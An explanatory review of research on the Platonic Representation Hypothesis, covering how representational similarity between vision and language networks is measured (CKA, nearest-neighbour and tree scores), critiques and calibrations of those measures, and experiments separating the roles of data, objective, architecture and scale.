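# Why different neural networks converge on similar representations: data, objective, architecture or scale

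## What the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the conjecture that, as neural networks grow larger and more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they differ in design, training and the kind of data they take in. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the world. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the conjecture is that networks recover something of the reality that casts them.

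A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs do well on an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text or naming the object in a photograph. The objective doesn't specify what the intermediate lists should look like. Two networks could in principle group the same photographs very differently in these lists, but they group them in surprisingly similar ways. Four things might explain this similarity: the data, the objective, the architecture (how the layers connect) and the scale of the network and its training. Huh and colleagues argue that all four contribute and that scale is the main driver.

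### Kernels and similarity scores

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces internally for that input. Comparing these numbers one by one across networks doesn't show whether their representations are similar. For example, network A might represent a photograph of a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.96, 0.28) and a truck as (0, 1), while network B represents the cat as (0, 1), the dog as (−0.28, 0.96) and the truck as (−1, 0). B's cat has the same numbers as A's truck because B's arrangement is A's rotated by a quarter turn. The rotation doesn't change how the photographs relate to each other within a network. Multiplying the corresponding numbers for two photographs and adding the products gives 0.96 for cat and dog, 0.28 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck in both networks.

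This table of similarities between all pairs of inputs is the kernel, and representational similarity is the degree to which two kernels agree. (Many of the papers call this "alignment", which has another meaning in AI safety.) Kernels also let researchers compare networks across modalities (types of data, such as images and text). For example, they can compare a vision network's kernel for a thousand photographs with a language network's kernel for the captions, listed in the same order, even though the two networks share no inputs.

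Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole tables of similarities. It first subtracts averages from each table, so that uniformly high similarities don't raise the score. It then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the geometric mean of the same sum computed for each table with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating a representation or rescaling all of it leaves the score unchanged. The score depends on the similarity of every pair, including pairs that nobody would think to compare, such as an orange and Bill Gates, an example from Huh and colleagues.

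The mutual nearest-neighbor score asks for less. Take a gallery of n items. For item i, let A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbors according to network A, and B(i) the set according to network B. The score for the item is

s(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

and the score for the two networks is the average of s(i) over all items. If they share 2 of an input's 10 nearest neighbors, the score for that input is 0.2. The order of the ten does not matter, nor does their distance. Two networks that picked neighbors at random from the other n − 1 items would score k/(n − 1) on average, the chance level that *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) also uses in a test on astronomical data. For k = 10 and n = 1,024 that is about 0.01.

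The two scores can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks. Shi, Han and colleagues note in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that stretching all distances nonlinearly while keeping their order leaves every neighbor set unchanged but can lower CKA.

Researchers knew before 2024 that separately trained networks resemble one another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starts and found near-perfect counterparts for some features and none for others. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA into use for comparing networks. They found that wider networks were more alike, and that networks trained on two different image collections matched in their early layers but not in their later ones.

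### The two experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They tested each model on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which measures how well a representation works for tasks the model was not trained on. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 percent of the best result among the 78. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the mutual nearest-neighbor score within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes. The more tasks the models in a group solved, the more similar their representations were.

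The sample is lopsided, though. Sixty of the 78 models are convolutional networks of modest size (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) trained contrastively, many of them on synthetic images. Another 17 are vision transformers, from tiny to giant, trained in four ways, and one is an untrained network. A group of models that solve few tasks can therefore differ from a group that solve many in data, objective, architecture and size all at once. The experiment shows that competence and similarity go together in this collection, but not which of the four causes is responsible.

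The second experiment compared vision models with language models, and most of the later debate is about it. The researchers took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They ran the images through vision transformers trained in various ways and the captions through language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), then compared the neighbors of each image with the neighbors of its caption. They measured skill at language modeling by how compactly a model could encode a sample of web text. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with that skill, and better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on paired images and text, scored highest, as expected, and lost some of its lead after further training on image classification.

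The similarity clearly increases but reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means an image and its caption share, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbors. By chance they would share a tenth of a neighbor, so the overlap is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap up to 1 is noise or reflects major differences. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, which tends to overstate the similarity because the scores are noisy.

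"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that an earlier attempt with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. It defends the neighbor score by arguing that CKA is too strict, since the exact distance between two unrelated things may not matter. When CKA was restricted to each item's nearest neighbors, the trend became clearer as the number of neighbors shrank. Among the 78 vision models, most of the measures tested ranked pairs of models in much the same order. Across modalities, the results depended more on the measure and on how the vision model had learned. The evidence for convergence therefore comes from the measure that showed it best, and it concerns which items lie close together. A claim about the whole layout would need more evidence. Critics have since applied several corrections to both scores.

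### Three pressures

Why should the similarity grow at all? Huh and colleagues offer three hypotheses.

Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer representations that work, because each example and each task rules some out. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can use fur, wheels or the background, but one that must also name breeds, judge distances and recognize rooms has fewer options. A single training objective can have the same effect if it combines many tasks. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction and contrastive learning (training a network to tell related pairs from unrelated ones) among such objectives, and contrast them with the single task of labeling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection.

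The capacity hypothesis is that larger networks are more likely to converge on the same representation. Suppose that a given objective has one best representation. Small networks may be unable to express it and so settle on different approximations. Large networks can come close to it even if their architectures differ, so architecture should matter less as size increases. Huh and colleagues state that this argument extends to networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar optima. If predicting words and reconstructing images have different optima, adding parameters will bring each kind of network closer to its own optimum.

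Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. This simplicity bias hypothesis would explain why larger networks converge even though they have more ways of fitting the same data. Part of the bias comes from penalties used in training, such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small, but some of it appears without any penalty and seems inherent to deep networks. Of the four causes, the bias falls mostly under architecture, together with the training method, and scale strengthens it.

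All three causes are plausible, but neither experiment tests them separately. That would require studies that change one cause while holding the others fixed. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, add that the three causes explain why similarity might increase but not why there is any to begin with. Huh and colleagues give an answer to that in the mathematical part of their paper.

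### The mathematical argument

The argument describes an idealized world and shows that certain networks in it must end up with the same kernel. The world consists of a sequence of separate events, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. Nobody sees the events directly, but a camera turns each one into an image, a writer turns it into a sentence, and other modalities work the same way.

Some events tend to occur close together in time. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, expresses by how much:

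PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability of drawing a and b as a pair that occurs close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If red cars and fire stations each make up 10 percent of events and are independent, they form 1 percent of the pairs, and their PMI is log 1 = 0. If they form 4 percent of the pairs instead, their PMI is log 4, about 1.39. PMI is negative for events that occur together less often than they would by chance.

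A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The network maps each observation to a vector and scores a pair by the inner product of its two vectors, the same calculation that gives each entry of a kernel. The optimal score depends only on how much more often the pair occurs together than it would at random, and the logarithm of that ratio is the PMI. With enough data and a good enough optimizer, the network's kernel therefore becomes the PMI table of its observations, plus a constant.

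Inner products cannot reproduce every table, but Huh and colleagues prove that they can reproduce this one if co-occurrence in the world is smooth enough. They call this condition "somewhat strict" and expect that it can be relaxed.

So far the result covers one modality at a time. A vision network learns the co-occurrence statistics of images, and a language network learns those of sentences. To conclude that the image and sentence PMI tables are equal, Huh and colleagues assume that observations in each modality correspond one-to-one with events. Under this assumption, each event yields exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events yield the same image or sentence. Two images then co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, as do the corresponding sentences, so the PMI tables for images, sentences and events are all equal. Any network of this kind, in any modality, therefore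 learns the kernel of the events.

This last step fails without the assumption, as the car example shows. Suppose blue cars also make up 10 percent of events but have no special tie to fire stations, so their PMI is 0. The vision network keeps red and blue cars apart, with values of 1.39 and 0. If a writer describes both as "a car", that caption has a probability of 20 percent, and its pairing with fire stations makes up 5 percent of all pairs. Its PMI is then log 2.5, or about 0.92, a value that does not appear in the image table for these events. Both networks have learned the statistics of their data perfectly, yet their kernels differ. More scale will not help, because the language network never received the cars' color.

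The proof is also limited to contrastive learners, whereas the language models in the Wikipedia experiment learn by predicting the next word. Huh and colleagues cite other work in which predictive training picks up similar statistics, and they present their argument as one concrete candidate for what networks converge to. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a related theorem for networks that learn to give two views of one thing matching representations. Trained separately on any number of modalities, such networks end up with the same representation apart from a rotation. Like the proof by Huh and colleagues, the theorem places a demand on observations, but in a different form. Each modality must render a single world without loss, though Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption captures only part of a photograph.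 The training pairs in every modality must also relate the same states of that world. When the pairs differ, Balestriero and LeCun can still put a limit on how much the representations disagree.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Wikipedia experiment relies on the same assumption, that each image has one caption and each caption has one image. Real captions fit many pictures, and the experiment cannot show what happens to the similarity when the pairing is not one-to-one.

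Huh and colleagues ran a small check of the idea that images and text share co-occurrence statistics. They counted which colors lie within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, converted the counts to PMI and used it to arrange the colors in three dimensions. They also arranged 20 color words in three dimensions, using the distances between language models' representations of them. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive color. The result comes from a domain in which words and pixels carry much the same information. The image side used only co-occurrence counts and no trained network, so the result bears on whether the statistics agree and gives little evidence about what networks learn from them.

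### What Huh and colleagues concede

The first objection that *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* raises to its own claim is that some information may exist in only one modality. Language may not be able to describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture may not be able to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases, the paper suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which similarity rises only up to a cap that depends on how much information the two signals share and on the capacity of each model. To test this, the paper used a language model to condense long image descriptions to various lengths. The longer the description, the more similar its representation was to that of the image. This is what we would expect if there were a cap, but it doesn't show how high the cap is for ordinary text.

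Special-purpose systems may not converge either. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may need representations with little in common, and a narrow task can reward shortcuts unrelated to the wider world. Huh and colleagues see no comparable convergence in robotics yet, which they attribute partly to slow, expensive hardware that limits the amount of data.

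*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also mentions that researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like humans, and that they favor designs that run well on the chips available. This caveat deserves more weight than its place near the end of the paper suggests, because these shared habits could make networks increasingly similar whatever the structure of reality.

### Three claims under one name

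Discussions of the hypothesis often conflate three claims: that separately trained networks are similar at a given moment, that they become more similar with scale and capability (convergence proper), and that they are approaching a model of reality. Huh and colleagues partly distinguish these claims. They borrow the term "Anna Karenina scenario" for a world in which all well-performing networks represent things alike, and their own hypothesis adds that this common representation reflects the reality behind the data. Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five theses, with separate ones for whether the shared structure is accurate, whether its accuracy is increasing and whether it captures what is fundamental. The thesis that some shared structure exists is presupposed by all the others, but growing similarity and accuracy do not imply each other.

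The evidence for the three claims is not equally strong. Scores well above chance support the first. The second rests on the two trends, in a measure that compares only near neighbors. Shi and colleagues observe that the ideal learners in the mathematical argument agree on all distances. That is a much stricter criterion than sharing near neighbors, so even a steady rise in the neighbor score would not establish the formal claim. The third is supported by the mathematical argument and by the finding that language models whose representations were closer to those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But general skill could produce both the better test results and the closer match.

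Several philosophical critics accept that networks are growing alike but deny that the third claim follows. Ramidi and Scharp use the example of dragons. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" lie near the words for serpents and monsters in each language, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of the same creatures, so the shared structure extends to things that do not exist. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a horse in bad light sets off the same internal state as a dog, that state could stand for dogs, or for dogs and badly lit horses. If two networks shared this state and made the same error, their kernels would match perfectly, but the match would not settle what the state stands for. *Reality and Practice* accepts the measurements and the mathematics but treats the Platonic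 part as an addition that purely relational methods neither need nor support.

These objections are strongest against a metaphysical reading, in which networks uncover the ultimate makeup of the world. Landau and Keren allow for a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The formal part of the 2024 paper fits the modest reading well, since an "event" there can be just an index that links observations. Even the modest reading goes beyond the first two claims, because networks that all learn from the web could grow increasingly alike by modeling what people choose to photograph and write down, including errors.

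## Similarity between trained models after the measurements are corrected

A similarity score can rise with model size even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this happens with CKA and several related scores, because larger networks are wider and have more layers. The paper corrects the scores for both effects and repeats Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models.

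### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

The width d of a representation is the count of numbers in it. Suppose that two networks of width d produce pure noise for n inputs. Each number in one network will still correlate slightly with each number in the other, by accident. The standard (linear) form of CKA adds up the squares of all these covariances, and since squares can't cancel, the accidents accumulate. If every number has a variance of 1, each square averages 1/(n − 1), and the d² pairs of numbers add up to d²/(n − 1). CKA divides this sum by a quantity that grows only in proportion to d, which leaves

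chance CKA ≈ d/n

as long as d is well below n. Two unrelated networks of width 50 would score about 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, and two of width 100 about 0.1. In the Wikipedia experiment, d/n ran from 0.19 to 8. In simulations with noise, raw CKA approached 0.8 for the widest representations.

Width can inflate CKA even when two networks really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple case that, with a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two partly related networks approaches 1 as they become wider, whatever its true value. In a very wide random representation, any two different inputs are nearly unrelated, so each input's similarity to itself dominates both kernels, and those entries match whether or not the networks are related. The mutual nearest-neighbor score avoids this because its chance level depends on k and n but not on width.

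Depth affects the measured similarity because Huh and colleagues reported the best match among all pairs of layers, and with more pairs, a high score by chance is more likely. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200. The expected increase from chance grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but it is larger for deeper networks. Deeper networks are usually wider too, so the effects of depth and width reinforce each other.

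### Correction by shuffling

The correction, called calibration, estimates the chance level from the data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle for all layers. Both networks' representations stay exactly as they were, and only the pairing is lost.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
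4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. Sort these scores together with the real one, and take the value at the 95 percent mark as the threshold τ.
5. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the result is negative.

For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1. Step 3 has to include the search for the best layers, because deeper models still scored higher when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

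They applied the method to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbor score barely changed with k = 10, from 0.85 to 0.84, and stayed at 0.79 with k = 100.

Gröger and colleagues say the trend in CKA largely disappeared, but its corrected value is still 0.45. How much remains depends on the version of CKA. The trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 for a version whose formula already subtracts the chance baseline, and from 0.83 to 0.35 for one with a nonlinear kernel. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above the shuffled scores on both CKA and the neighbor score, so the overall layouts of these networks do resemble each other. The correction mainly weakens the evidence that they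 become more alike with scale.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are neighbors. They say it refines the Platonic version rather than refutes it. Networks with the same overall layout would also share neighbors, so the Aristotelian claim follows from the Platonic one but is weaker. It doesn't extend to distances between neighbors either, because a form of CKA that counts only short distances showed no similarity after calibration.

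Shuffling is a weak baseline because it sets the zero point at no relation between the representations. Untrained networks would be a stricter baseline, since they process the same inputs without having learned anything.

### Larger galleries

With k = 10 and 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbors make up about one percent of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues argue that this is too coarse to test for a shared representation, since some items count as neighbors only because the gallery contains nothing closer. One of their examples is a caption about a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog. Among 1,024 captions, its nearest neighbors in the language model include captions about a Welsh beach and a Swiss mountain. Among a million, they include captions about a beach, a map and a satellite image of the same island. These are better matches for the caption, but a vision model is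 unlikely to place a map near a photograph of a lighthouse.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million images from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. For DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

Agreement between models within one modality was far more stable. In galleries of up to a million items, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbor 59 to 62 percent of the time, and two DINOv2 models did so 35 to 45 percent of the time. Models from one family should agree more than unrelated models, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't share a training recipe, also fell much less than agreement between the image and text models. A large gallery therefore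 doesn't by itself push the score to zero.

The chance level falls as well, and much faster than the score. With 1,024 items it is about 0.0098, so a score of 0.135 is about 14 times chance. With 15 million it is 10/15,000,000, or about 0.00000067, so 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. (Koepke and colleagues give a factor of about 800, which fits the chance level for one million items.)

Agreement can fall this far and still be far above chance if networks share broad groupings but differ in the detail within them. Suppose that two networks sort images into the same 100 equal groups, but each arranges the images within a group in its own way. In a gallery of 1,024, a group has about ten members, so an image's ten nearest neighbors are more or less its whole group, and the score is close to 1. In a gallery of 15 million, a group has 150,000 members, so the two networks' sets of ten neighbors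 are almost independent within the group, and the score drops to about 0.00007. The relation between the networks hasn't changed, but a high score in the larger gallery requires finer agreement, which they lack. Consistent with this explanation, the score remained stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k with the gallery size so that it always covered one percent of the items.

In this example the score would be about 100 times chance in both galleries. The rise from 14 to 12,000 therefore suggests that real networks share distinctions finer than a hundred broad groups, but near-duplicates could account for part of it. Koepke and colleagues removed identical captions and nearly identical images, but some copies remained, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels. Both networks will tend to place such a copy next to the original. Most of the single nearest neighbors that still matched in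 the large galleries were near-duplicates. A score of 0.008 for 1,024 queries with ten neighbors each amounts to only 82 shared neighbors. If half of them were copies, the ratio would drop to 6,000, and if nearly all were, little fine agreement would be left. The ratio shows that the two models are related, but it is a poor guide to how finely they agree.

The absolute score matters more for the hypothesis because, as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would agree at every level of detail. The upward trend is also coarse. In the gallery of a million items, stronger language models were no longer more similar to DINOv2 with k = 10, but they were with k = 10,000. This also qualifies the Aristotelian version, since the "local" neighborhoods in that study each covered a hundredth of a small gallery.

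The April 2026 version of the paper by Koepke and colleagues includes a more direct test on ImageNet. The gallery held 49 images from each of 1,000 classes, with long machine-written captions. The nearest neighbor came from the right class 46 percent of the time for DINOv2 and 58 percent for OpenLLaMA, but the two models chose the same item only about 11 percent of the time. That is still more than agreement on classes alone would produce. Two models that always chose the same class and picked at random within it would choose the same item once in 49 times, or about 2 percent.

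The newest version replaces this test with one that ranks all pairs of ImageNet images from closest to farthest and correlates the rankings of two models. The correlation between image and text models was 51 to 58 percent of the correlation between vision models. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. However, the figure rose to 77 to 85 percent when they ranked only pairs within the same class, so a split into shared categories and unshared details is probably too simple.

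### Several captions for one image

The proof by Huh and colleagues needs a one-to-one pairing of images and texts. To see what happens without one, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. The score with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per image.

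The fall comes from how the score counts neighbors, so it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. With twelve images for one prompt, an image's nearest neighbors are mostly other images made from the same prompt. The language model has only one copy of that prompt, so the prompt's nearest neighbors have to be other prompts. The two lists of neighbors then differ even if both models represent the content in the same way. CKA hardly moved on the same data, staying between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 for captions. In April, Koepke and colleagues left open whether the fall reflected the models or the score, but in the newest version they attribute it to the score. The test therefore gives no reason to think the models are less similar, but it shows that the neighbor score is unreliable when the pairing isn't one-to-one.

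### Newer language models

If scale drives convergence, language models stronger than those of 2024 should be more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating benchmark results to similarity with the vision model DINOv2 across the original study's 19 language models, then checked whether 36 newer models fell on it. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new models' average similarity, and negative for worse ones.

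The trend partly continued on two benchmarks close to the original ones, with an R² of 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text and 0.30 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. Newer models did better on these tests without becoming more similar to DINOv2. Models that had only been pretrained also departed from the trend, so fine-tuning can't explain this. With calibrated CKA, R² was negative on all six benchmarks, although the original CKA trend was already weak.

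The result is evidence against a steady rise in similarity, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. The only vision models tested were four sizes of DINOv2, and better ones might have raised the similarity further. The language models were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The choice of capability benchmark also matters, because a model can improve at school mathematics without learning anything new about what objects look like. Benchmarks closer to ordinary language may be the fairer test.

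### Which items are related and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with global scores that depend on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that these scores differ in two ways. CKA could lose its trend because it is global or because it compares distances. To tell which, they needed a global score that ignores distances.

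They built one from minimum spanning trees. Such a tree connects all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. It can be built by going through all pairs from closest to farthest and linking a pair only if no chain of earlier links already connects it. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

If two networks both place a cat close to a dog and a truck close to a bus, each of the four items has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, and the neighbor score with k = 1 is perfect. The trees connect all four items, so they also need a link between the animals and the vehicles. If one network's tree links the dog to the truck and the other's links the cat to the bus, the trees share two of their three links.

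On the same 204 pairs, the tree score stayed significant after calibration and generally rose with model size. It ranked the pairs almost exactly as the neighbor score did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods.

They then gave each shared link or neighbor less weight the more its distance differed between the two networks. Under a mild penalty, a 10 percent difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.91, and the scores kept 86 percent of their value for neighbors and 83 percent for trees. Under a stricter penalty, the same difference reduces the weight to 0.39, and the scores kept 39 percent for neighbors and 35 percent for trees. Any penalty causes some loss, but the rise with model size also flattened for both, which is more informative. The two diverged under the strictest penalty, with 90 percent of pairs still significant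 for neighbors and 40 percent for trees. Otherwise, whether a score compared distances mattered much more than whether it was local or global.

This is a fair correction to the Aristotelian reading, but the tree is less global than it sounds. It always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are as local as possible. This could account for much of the 0.968. You et al. acknowledge that single links may be short, and that by "global" they mean that the tree as a whole connects every item. Scoring only the links that bridge separate groups would be a sharper test. They also used the gallery of 1,024 items, so the doubts about coarseness apply here too. Still, both calibrated studies find little of the convergence in distances that the mathematical argument by Huh et al. requires.

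None of these studies can establish why the networks' representations are similar, because they also compare finished models that differ in several respects at once. Shuffling captions removes chance similarity, but not similarity that arises because two models learned from the same web pages. The rise in similarity within single families of language models hints at an effect of scale, since models in a family have much the same design and data. But larger models in a family also predict text better, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from the effect of what a model has learned.

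## Studies that separate data, objective, architecture and scale

Training pairs of large networks that differ in only one respect is expensive, so most such experiments use small networks. The evidence on larger networks comes mainly from comparing models that have already been trained.

### Shared examples and shared labels

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, learned all 100 classes and saw the same number of training photographs, but the share of those photographs they had in common ranged from none to all. The fitted CKA on test photographs rose from 0.45 when the networks shared no training photographs to 0.57 when they shared all of them.

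It is better to compare these scores with 0.57 than with 1, because 0.57 is the score for two networks with the same architecture, objective and data. Networks that had no training photographs in common scored about four fifths of that. A second image collection gave nearly the same result (0.49 to 0.61), and small language models trained on Shakespeare went from 0.80 to 0.87. Variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, scored about 0.99 at every overlap, so their scores could not show an effect of overlap. Li and colleagues did not calibrate their scores, so network width could have raised all of them. But width can't explain why the scores increased with overlap, because both networks in a pair always had the same width.

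Datasets with no examples in common can still be closely related. Two halves of CIFAR-100 come from one distribution, with the same classes, the same image size and the same selection process. Splitting a dataset therefore can't test the Platonic hypothesis, which makes the stronger claim that networks converge even when their datasets have only the world they describe in common, as with one network trained on ships' logs and another trained on satellite images of the oceans.

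In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained small language models on mixtures of up to three text collections, from sources such as Shakespeare, children's stories and computer code, and varied how many collections two models had in common. On text from collections that neither model had seen, the fitted CKA rose from 0.58 with none in common to 1.00 with all in common. In the other experiment, sharing examples within one collection raised it by only 0.05 to 0.07 on unseen collections, which suggests that the distribution matters more than the individual examples. How much more is uncertain, because the two experiments should give roughly the same result when the training data are identical, but the fitted CKA on unseen collections was 1.00 in this experiment and about 0.85 in the other.

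Li and colleagues built a dataset in which each image combines a shape, a digit and a color, so they could vary the objective while keeping the images the same. The fitted CKA between two networks was about 0.01 when one learned to name the shape and the other the digit, 0.33 when each learned to name two attributes, one of them shared, and 0.65 when both learned to name all three. Training the same architecture on the same images therefore doesn't guarantee any similarity between representations if the labels require different information.

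The tasks also became harder as they became more similar, going from 8 or 10 classes to 800. The rise could come from the overlap between the tasks, or from each task leaving fewer representations that work, as Huh and colleagues' multitask hypothesis predicts. The experiment did not include a pair of networks that both named only the shape, which would help to separate these explanations.

Sharing more classes did not always make networks' representations more similar either. Li and colleagues varied how many CIFAR-100 classes two networks had in common. As the overlap grew, the fitted CKA fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100 test images, although it rose on images of digits. They suggest that the representations were more spread out at high overlap. But CKA ignores overall scale, so a wider spread alone can't lower it, and the fall remains unexplained.

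These experiments establish that both data and labels can cause similarity, but only in small networks, and they never paired two different architectures.

### Comparisons of existing vision models

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Its main measure is whether the pattern of similarities between models on one dataset carries over to another, rather than how similar two models are. For example, if three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on photographs of animals, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on satellite images, the consistency is perfect because every score drops by the same amount.

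Across all models and pairs of datasets, the correlation between the similarity scores averaged 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between classifiers and models trained on images with text. Model size had a smaller effect than the objective, and architecture had little effect. The self-supervised models were less similar to one another than the image-text models were, but their similarity scores were more consistent across datasets.

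In the same study, image-text models were the most similar group and formed their own cluster, while models did not visibly cluster by architecture or size. However, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of the image-text models were trained on ImageNet. The cluster could therefore reflect captioned web data as much as the objective.

Ciernik and colleagues found that the link between how well two models classify images and how similar their representations are depends on the images. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, two models that both classified well also had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs classified well with quite different representations. Huh and colleagues' finding that competent models have similar representations may therefore not hold for every kind of image.

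Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined which parts of a representation recur across models. They computed kernels for 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects and broke each kernel down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so one might give high weights to animals and another to red things. They then matched the dimensions of each pair of models one-to-one and scored each dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in the other models, correcting for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model reached about 0.84, so even the most widespread dimensions were far from identical across models.

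Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how widely its dimensions recurred. Architecture did not predict this either among 64 models trained on the same classification task. The researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for recurrence.

This result doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant to whether two given models are alike, because each model's score is an average over all the other models. Transformers and convolutional networks could each share most dimensions with their own kind and still have equal averages. The evidence is also limited because some comparisons included very few models. In one comparison of nine models, the objective accounted for an estimated 38 percent of the variation, but the effect was not statistically significant.

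The best-controlled comparison did find an effect of the objective. Its networks had the same architecture and training images, but each was trained on a different visual task. The type of task accounted for about 60 percent of the variation, and naming objects or scenes produced more widely shared dimensions than tasks such as removing noise.

Data mattered little among models trained on large, varied collections. Seven CLIP models trained on different web datasets differed less in recurrence than seven models picked at random. But in a separate comparison of four networks, one trained only on faces scored about half as high as those trained on diverse objects. Ciernik and colleagues also found that less diverse training data noticeably affected consistency. Data may therefore have a small effect in surveys of existing models only because large web collections resemble one another.

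### Comparison with brains

If the dimensions that recur across models come from the visual world and not from how engineers build the models, brains should have them too. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Models whose dimensions recurred more widely better predicted both the recordings (r = 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76). Within each model, the more widespread half of the dimensions predicted human choices with 42 percent accuracy and the other half with 37 percent, where guessing gives 33 percent.

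Earlier work, including a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues that supplied most of the 162 models, had found that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for predicting brain responses. The newer study adds that the dimensions models share with each other also tend to be the ones they share with brains. Human raters found 78 percent of the least widespread dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4 percent of the most widespread.

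Either a common visual world or human choices could explain this. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the models they sampled suit tasks people find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects. They also examined nine models with extra training on human similarity judgments, and the dimensions of eight had become more widespread across models. Human preferences can therefore move a model toward the common structure, and most models have learned some of these preferences from labels, captions or the selection of photographs.

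### Untrained networks

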